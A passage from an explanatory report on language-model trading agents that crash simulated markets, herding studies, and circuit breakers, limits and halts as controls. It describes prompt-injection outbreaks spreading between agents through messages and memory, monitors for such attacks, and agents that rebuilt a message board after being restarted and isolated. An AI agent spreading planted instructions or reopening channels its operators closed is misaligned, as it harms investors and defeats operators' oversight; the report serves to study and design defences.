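The formula for value traders also gives a rough estimate of loop gain. Suppose a further fall of $1 leads an extra fraction x of the 400 agents to sell in each cycle. They sell 400 × 300 × x ÷ 240 = 500x shares a second, which lowers the price by $6.25x, so the gain is above one if x is more than 16%. DeepSeek's selling rose to 89% at a 6% fall, or about 15 percentage points for each 1%, so the gain was probably close to one.

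If agents decide every 60 seconds, the same selling happens four times as fast and the gain rises to nearly four. With the larger program, the price fall in the simulation then deepened to 35.9%. Each agent starts with only 300 shares, so the selling eventually stops and value traders can push the price back up.

This estimate assumes that selling rises evenly as the price falls. It also can't separate agents who sold because of other agents' sales from those who would have sold because of the program alone. Doubling the number of value traders gives some evidence on this. If agents sold the same number of shares regardless of the price, the doubling should halve the fall they added. With the larger program, the added fall did halve, from 8.1 percentage points to 4.0, so most of those agents may have been reacting to the program itself. With the smaller program, it shrank from 4.0 points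 to 0.9, so the agents' selling clearly depended on how far the price fell.

A direct test of feedback among the agents would show them the prices from a run without any agents, while still letting their sales affect the simulated market. If the crash stayed just as deep, feedback would have contributed little. Wang and Saxena ran a check with live model calls, in which the model saw prices that its own agents had moved, and the headline caused crashes about as often as before. But they used Luna, the model least likely to reveal feedback through prices.

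A small change in instructions can create this feedback. When Wang and Saxena gave agents five investor personalities, including a momentum trader who follows price trends, the smaller selling program triggered a flash crash in every run with 400 Luna agents, though it had never done so with the original prompt.

### Thin trading and shared timing

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on how the market is set up. In this market, selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as it might for a thinly traded company. Wang and Saxena also tested deeper markets and found that the number of agents needed grew roughly in proportion to the depth. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026,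 but all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same stock and make decisions the way a single model does.

Other changes show how much the results depend on agents behaving alike:

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall with the larger program and 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all DeepSeek | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60–600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
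| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

(These checks used a slightly different number of runs, so the first figure is 93% instead of 92%.)

Varying the timing helped most after the headline, although 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Giving agents holdings of different sizes didn't help, since the headline still caused a crash in every run with 200 or 400 agents. Mixing models hardly helped against the headline because all three models sold in response to it. It helped more against the selling programs, since a third of the agents were copies of Luna, which ignored falling prices. Diversity therefore reduces the risk only if the agents differ in their response to the particular shock.

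A real crash could be milder than the simulated one because human owners could overrule the agents, and other investors might notice a bargain and buy more than the simulated value traders do. It could also be worse. The simulated value traders never leave the market, whereas nearly all the buyers did in 2010. The simulation also has only one stock, so a crash cannot spread between markets as it did from futures to shares that year.

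In another test, the headline was true and the company had lost 8% of its value, so some fall in price was justified. With 400 agents, however, the price fell 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so even accurate news led to too much selling. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model largely prevented these crashes in the simulation.

### Following the crowd less than people do

Other experiments with language model traders had less alarming results. Economists call it herding when traders copy others instead of relying on their own information. Suppose each trader gets a private tip to buy or sell that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get tips to buy, and they do. The third gets a tip to sell but can work out that the first two probably had tips to buy, so buying is still the better bet. Everyone after that can reason the same way, which leads to an information cascade,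 where traders' own tips no longer affect what they do.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee (2025) that repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. But when told to maximise profit, as a company's trading agent probably would be, the models began to form cascades when doing so was profitable.

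These results are consistent with the headline crashes. In the herding experiment, each trader had a separate tip, so relying on it made the group more diverse. But an agent that never copies anyone will still sell with the others if they all receive the same false headline.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of shared reaction in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations, then removed the part of each response that depended on the gap between the stock's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, whether or not the models came from the same company. Averaging even a very large number of models would remove only about half of this remaining variation, so by the formula for correlated forecasters, the whole group is equivalent to about two independent models.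 But the link with capability is based on only 21 pairs of seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the study's statistics suggest.

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which agents saw a signal of the stock's true value. Replacing random traders with Claude or Gemini agents kept the price closer to that value, and adding more of these agents kept it closer still. Acting alike helped here because the agents were right. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. With only language model agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions rather than judging poorly. Each market used copies of a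 single model, so the results don't show whether similarity between different models makes a market less stable.

Experiments without planted falsehoods have had mixed results on bubbles, in which prices rise well above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices usually stayed near the asset's true value and rarely went through the booms and busts that people produce. TwinMarket, in which language model traders also use a simulated social network, did produce bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents expected recent price trends to continue and acted strongly on those expectations, which could feed a bubble because rising prices would lead to more buying. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour in markets of six agents varied widely between models.

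The market's rules matter too. In some laboratory markets, higher forecasts lead to more buying, which raises the price (positive feedback), while in others they lead producers to supply more, which lowers it (negative feedback). *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when given a memory of at least three periods, behaved differently in the two kinds of market, much as people do. A model that trades steadily in one market may therefore help to destabilise another.

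### No recorded case in a live market

None of these studies documents a flash crash caused by language model agents in a live market, though the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The trading systems that researchers publish also differ considerably from the simulated agents. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven such systems and found that none could place a real order without further work.

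The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence of safety, because a small crash in one thinly traded stock could easily be mistaken for ordinary volatility.

Investigators would also need to know why the agents sold. Order records show what an agent traded and when, but not which headline it had read or whether it was reacting to a falling price. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language model traders and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. In 2010, the SEC took about three months to analyze the stock market data, and it did not have to recover what a model had read before each order.

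## Circuit breakers, limits and other ways to halt a spiral

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, whatever the cause. In simulated markets with 400 language model traders, one such rule prevented nearly all the damage the agents would have done. The pause that US exchanges use for individual stocks never triggered after the fake headline.

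### From 250 points to price bands

US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, so each threshold became a smaller percentage of the index as it rose. The lowest threshold, a fall of 250 points, was about 12% of the index in 1988. By 1996 it was 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, and the SEC wanted halts only for declines of "historic proportions". The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. The circuit breakers first tripped on October 27, 1997, when a fall of 7.2% closed the market. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that the lowest threshold in the next version was about 900 points, or roughly 10% of the index at the time.

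Percentage falls in the S&P 500 now trigger market-wide trading halts. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

A halt based on the whole index might not trigger when a single stock crashes. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved as a pilot on May 31, 2012, covers individual stocks and replaced an earlier set of single-stock breakers, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. As the LULD Plan website describes it, a central system averages a stock's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, then sets a band above and below it. For large stocks the band is 5% for most of the day, and nobody can trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds,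 trading pauses for five minutes. According to the Federal Register (2013), the bands are meant to guard against mistaken trades and momentary gaps in buying, while the pause allows for more fundamental price moves.

A poor reference price can cause as many problems as a poor threshold. Some stocks don't trade in the opening auction, so the system needs another way to set their first reference price. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that trading pauses fell by more than 75% when regulators changed that method. Most of the earlier pauses were therefore probably unnecessary.

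### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers use circuit breakers when one program depends on another. If the second program fails, repeated requests waste resources and may prevent it from recovering. The breaker has three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, for example five in a row, the breaker refuses every request immediately.
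- **Half-open:** after a wait, for example 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

The half-open state makes the restart depend on evidence that the fault is gone, not just on elapsed time. A breaker like this would have suited the coding agents that made 2.4 million requests to a job queue, because after the first few rejections each background program would have sent about two requests a minute instead of 1,800.

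| Breaker | What it measures | Threshold | When activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7%, 13% or 20% | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day for 20% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down, large stocks | Price compared with its five-minute average | 5% for 15 seconds | After five minutes |
| Software circuit breaker | Failed requests to another program | The designer's choice | After a successful trial request |
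| Order freeze in the simulated market | Fall in price within 60 seconds | Three times the typical calm movement | After ten minutes |

### Three controls and 400 agents

The order freeze in the last row is one of three controls that Wang and Saxena tested in their simulated market. It blocks new orders from the agents without waiting for their slow models to respond. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's movement over a calm minute, or roughly 15 cents given the amount of random noise in the simulation.

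The second control sets two hard limits. An agent may not hold more than 300 shares, and it must stop trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position. The limits use the broker's prices instead of anything the model has read. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents, the ones that did the most damage:

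| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | Larger selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze helped in every case because the first sharp fall triggered it, which blocked orders that had not yet reached the market. The freeze can't undo a crash that starts outside the agents, so the larger selling program still lowered the price by 9.2%.

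The hard limits stop a fall by taking sellers out of the market. An agent that paid $100 a share has to stop trading when the price reaches about $97, so most of the selling ends soon after the price falls below that. But the headline still caused a flash crash in 6% of runs, because agents can sell before any of them has lost enough to be stopped.

The second-source check works only against false news, since the other two tests had no headline to confirm. It also has to cover nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents. A second outlet that copies the first adds no evidence. The real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so checking only the source's name would probably not have stopped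 any of them.

These results come from a market in which every agent had the controls. If only half of 400 agents had the freeze, the other 200 could probably still crash the price after a headline. A company that uses the freeze therefore can't prevent the crash alone, but it can stop its own agents from selling at the bottom.

Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published trading system designs describes a halt that works without a model call. Seven of the systems have released code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

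### A reference price that fell with the market

Wang and Saxena also added Limit Up-Limit Down to the market. It never paused trading after the fake headline in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the limits fell along with the price.

Suppose a $100 stock falls steadily by $2 a minute:

| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Five-minute average | Lower band (5% below average) |
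|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98 | $99.80 | $94.81 |
| 2 | $96 | $99.20 | $94.24 |
| 3 | $94 | $98.20 | $93.29 |
| 4 | $92 | $96.80 | $91.96 |

The stock loses 8% without touching the band, though by the fourth minute it is only four cents away. If it fell by $8 in a single minute, it would hit the band because the average would hardly have moved. So the rule limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. In the simulation, the price still fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

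The pause did better against the larger selling program, which lowered the price more abruptly. Trading paused about twice per run, and the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% instead of 17.3%. That is still well above the 9.2% fall with the order freeze.

A band around the previous day's close would have stopped the steady fall at $95, but it would also block trading at the right price whenever real news changed the stock's value by more than 5%. The order freeze avoids this trade-off by using a very low threshold over a very short period, which makes false alarms more likely.

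### Stop-losses that sell

A stop-loss is an order to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. It can protect one investor, but it may be disastrous when hundreds use it. Wang and Saxena tested three shocks with three models, running each combination 50 times. When they made agents sell at a 3% loss instead of halting, the price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 runs.

In this market, selling 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents when trading is calm. Suppose many agents hold 300 shares each and their stop-losses are 10 cents apart, at $97.00, $96.90, $96.80 and so on. Leaving out other buyers, a small dip to $97.00 has these effects:

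| Agents that have sold | Price | Agents whose stop-loss the price has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.88 | 2 |
| 2 | $96.76 | 3 |
| 3 | $96.64 | 4 |
| 5 | $96.40 | 7 |
| 10 | $95.80 | 13 |
| 20 | $94.60 | 25 |

Each sale lowers the price by 12 cents, and the stop-losses are only 10 cents apart, so each sale triggers another until every agent has sold. The loop gain is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. If the stop-losses were 15 cents apart, the gain would be 0.8, and the first sale would leave the price at $96.88, three cents above the next trigger.

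Spacing out the agents' stop-losses doesn't help for long. In the simulation, the effect of each sale on the price can grow fivefold, to 60 cents, as the price becomes more volatile. Keeping the gain below one would then require more than 60 cents between stop-losses. With 400 agents, the stop-losses would have to cover a range of about $240, but the stock is worth only $100.

A rule that makes an agent sell after a 3% loss can start a chain of further losses and forced sales. A limit that only stops the agent from trading after the same loss can't start such a chain, because it removes a seller from the market rather than adding one.

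The order freeze didn't stop the collapses because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the freeze on, the larger selling program still ended in a collapse in all 150 runs. A circuit breaker therefore has to cover automatic safety orders as well as the model's decisions.

### Halts when nothing is wrong

A sensitive breaker sometimes halts trading when there has been no shock. Two agents that each sell 300 shares at nearly the same moment move the price by about 24 cents, which exceeds the freeze's threshold. In an hour without any shock, the freeze halted a market with 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It halted a market with 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because they moved the price more by buying after small falls. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini market was closed for about 24 minutes of the hour on average.

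Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and weakened the protection only slightly. With the freeze and the hard limits together, no shock made the price fall more than 1.5 percentage points further than it did without agents, compared with about one point at the stricter threshold. The looser setting seems better here, but the right choice depends on the consequences of a halt. An investor who plans to hold a stock for months loses little from a ten-minute wait, but agents repairing a hospital's computer system might do real harm by stopping.

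The hard limits also reduced trading in calm periods because the cap on holdings was too low. Agents started with 300 shares and could hold no more than 300, so they couldn't buy until they had sold. With both controls, the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored it to 9.8% and changed the deepest falls under the hard limits by at most 0.1 points.

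In the simulation, the halt mostly prevented agents from selling for less than the stock was worth, even when the company had really lost value, which is when investors might worry that a halt will trap them. After the company lost 8% of its value, investors whose agents had no controls ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

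### Where there is no price to watch

A market price combines everyone's trades in one number that a simple program can monitor. Groups of agents that exchange messages have no comparable number, so their designers must monitor other signals.

The simplest control is a fixed limit on turns, retries or spending, but some developers leave it out. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, including 14 conversations between agents with no cap on turns. When the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty reply, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on the number of retries.

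Most toolkits for building agents already offer limits, but a limit has to cover the whole loop. Capping a conversation at ten turns won't stop a spiral if an outer loop can keep restarting it. Of the projects Hou and colleagues scanned, fewer than 1% had a confirmed problem. The scan could find only loops visible in the code, however, and a later check turned up seven it had missed. Hou and colleagues also didn't run the code, so it isn't clear how often these loops would run away in practice.

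Other signals could detect a spiral before it reaches a fixed limit. The cases described earlier suggest what each might catch:

| Signal | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Message or request rate | The coding agents' 2.4 million requests | The nine-day exchange of questions, at about 280 tokens an hour |
| Repeated content | The goodbyes that two copies of Claude couldn't finish | A false claim that each agent puts in its own words |
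| Spending on tokens | A long conversation that agents keep rereading | Background scripts that use no tokens |
| Contact between agents that should be isolated | The message board of July 2026 | Any group whose members are supposed to talk |

Nobody seems to have tested these signals as automatic halts the way Wang and Saxena tested the order freeze. The last signal looks the most promising where it applies, because a single message can be enough to trigger the halt. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so a breaker wouldn't have had to distinguish normal from dangerous conversation.

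False consensus is the hardest case because a group's messages may be no more frequent, repetitive or expensive when it adopts a false claim than when it adopts a true one. The message-checking layer in *From Spark to Fire* has a small circuit breaker for this, which limits how often an agent can try to rewrite a rejected claim. The layer performed well, but the results don't show how much the breaker contributed.

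*CASPIAN* (2026) monitors agents' messages, memory, tools and actions together to detect attacks that move between them. A planted instruction might arrive in a message, stay in a memory file and reappear as a command the next day, so a filter that checks one message at a time could miss the connection between these steps.

A monitor that compares each hour's traffic with the hour before could also repeat the problem with the exchange's moving average. Growth of 3% an hour would never look unusual, yet it would double the traffic every day. A fixed threshold avoids this but can go out of date, as the 250-point halt did, for example when a company doubles its number of agents.

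False alarms could be a greater burden than in a market because there are so many messages to check. Wang and Saxena cite a detector for prompts that copy themselves from one email assistant to another. In its own evaluation, it caught every such prompt and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless messages, but at that rate a board with 70,000 harmless messages would produce 1,050 false alarms. A breaker that halted the whole group each time would be unusable. It would make more sense to hold back only the flagged message, or to require several alarms close together before halting the group.

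### Limiting how far a message travels

Some controls lower the loop gain all the time, so they don't have to detect a spiral first. One is a limit on how many agents can read each message. Suppose a malicious instruction reaches k readers, and each one follows it and passes it on with probability p. The chance q that the outbreak eventually dies out is the smallest solution between zero and one of

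q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

because each reader must either fail to pass the instruction on (1 − p) or start a branch that later dies out (pq).

Wang and Saxena set p to published rates at which models follow instructions hidden in what they read. At the 10.7% measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of a lasting outbreak from one compromised agent is 85% with 20 readers, 14% with ten and zero with five. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.6%, the chance is 67% even with five readers. The real chances are probably lower, since an agent that follows an instruction doesn't always pass it on. The calculation also assumes that each infection is independent, and nobody has tested the limit in a running system of agents.

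Limiting readers has an advantage over finding and isolating compromised agents, because harm can also spread through agents that are working properly, such as one that sells because the price fell or a lawyer who cites an invented case from someone else's brief. Wang and Saxena conclude that only controls on the channel, such as price halts or citation checks, can stop this kind of spread.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) consider how separate an economy of AI agents should be from the human one. A stronger boundary could keep a crash among agents from reaching people's savings, but it would also limit what the agents could usefully do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) include destabilising dynamics among the main sources of risk from groups of agents. Both works are conceptual, and neither tests a way to halt a spiral.

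### What has to change during a pause

A trading halt works partly because it gives people outside the spiral time to notice that a stock is cheap, find out that a headline is false or overrule an agent. A group of agents that only read each other's messages has no such outsiders. After a ten-minute halt, they would read the same messages and probably continue where they left off. Even deleting the messages may not be enough, as OpenAI found when its agents built a new message board after the restart in July 2026.

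For trading agents, Wang and Saxena recommend saving the agents' memory after a crash, replaying the day with accurate data to find out which inputs were false, and isolating doubtful memories until someone has checked them. They didn't test this procedure. Operators of any group of agents could also imitate a circuit breaker's half-open state by restarting a few agents after fixing the suspected cause and letting the rest resume only if the problem doesn't return.

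### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Regulators already require some halts and limits for automated trading. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's RTS 6 requires algorithmic traders to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. Knight Capital was the first company the SEC punished under Rule 15c3-5. In August 2012, Knight's faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the company lost over $460 million.

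These rules suit a single firm whose program goes wrong. They would probably do little about 400 investors whose agents each sell 300 shares, because every order is small and uses no credit. Many firms may also lack basic controls for their own models. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of banking professionals in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

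The Bank of England is considering market-wide controls. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was testing how agents might herd (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility. She said the Bank's simulation work with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

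Breeden's speech was more cautious than some reports suggest. Breeden noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and didn't predict a meltdown or announce a new rule. But Breeden also said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a human probably can't approve everything an agent does. Euronext describes this as a change, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

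On June 23, 2026, a group of US House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of herding, and whether agents might act on false or manipulated information. They also asked whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, order-size limits and approval of trades. The safeguards they listed don't include an automatic halt, the control that worked against every shock in the simulation.

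They requested answers by July 31. The letter has no legal force, and the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by mid-August. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has warned elsewhere, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, against the agency being "too slow, too rigid" towards new technology.
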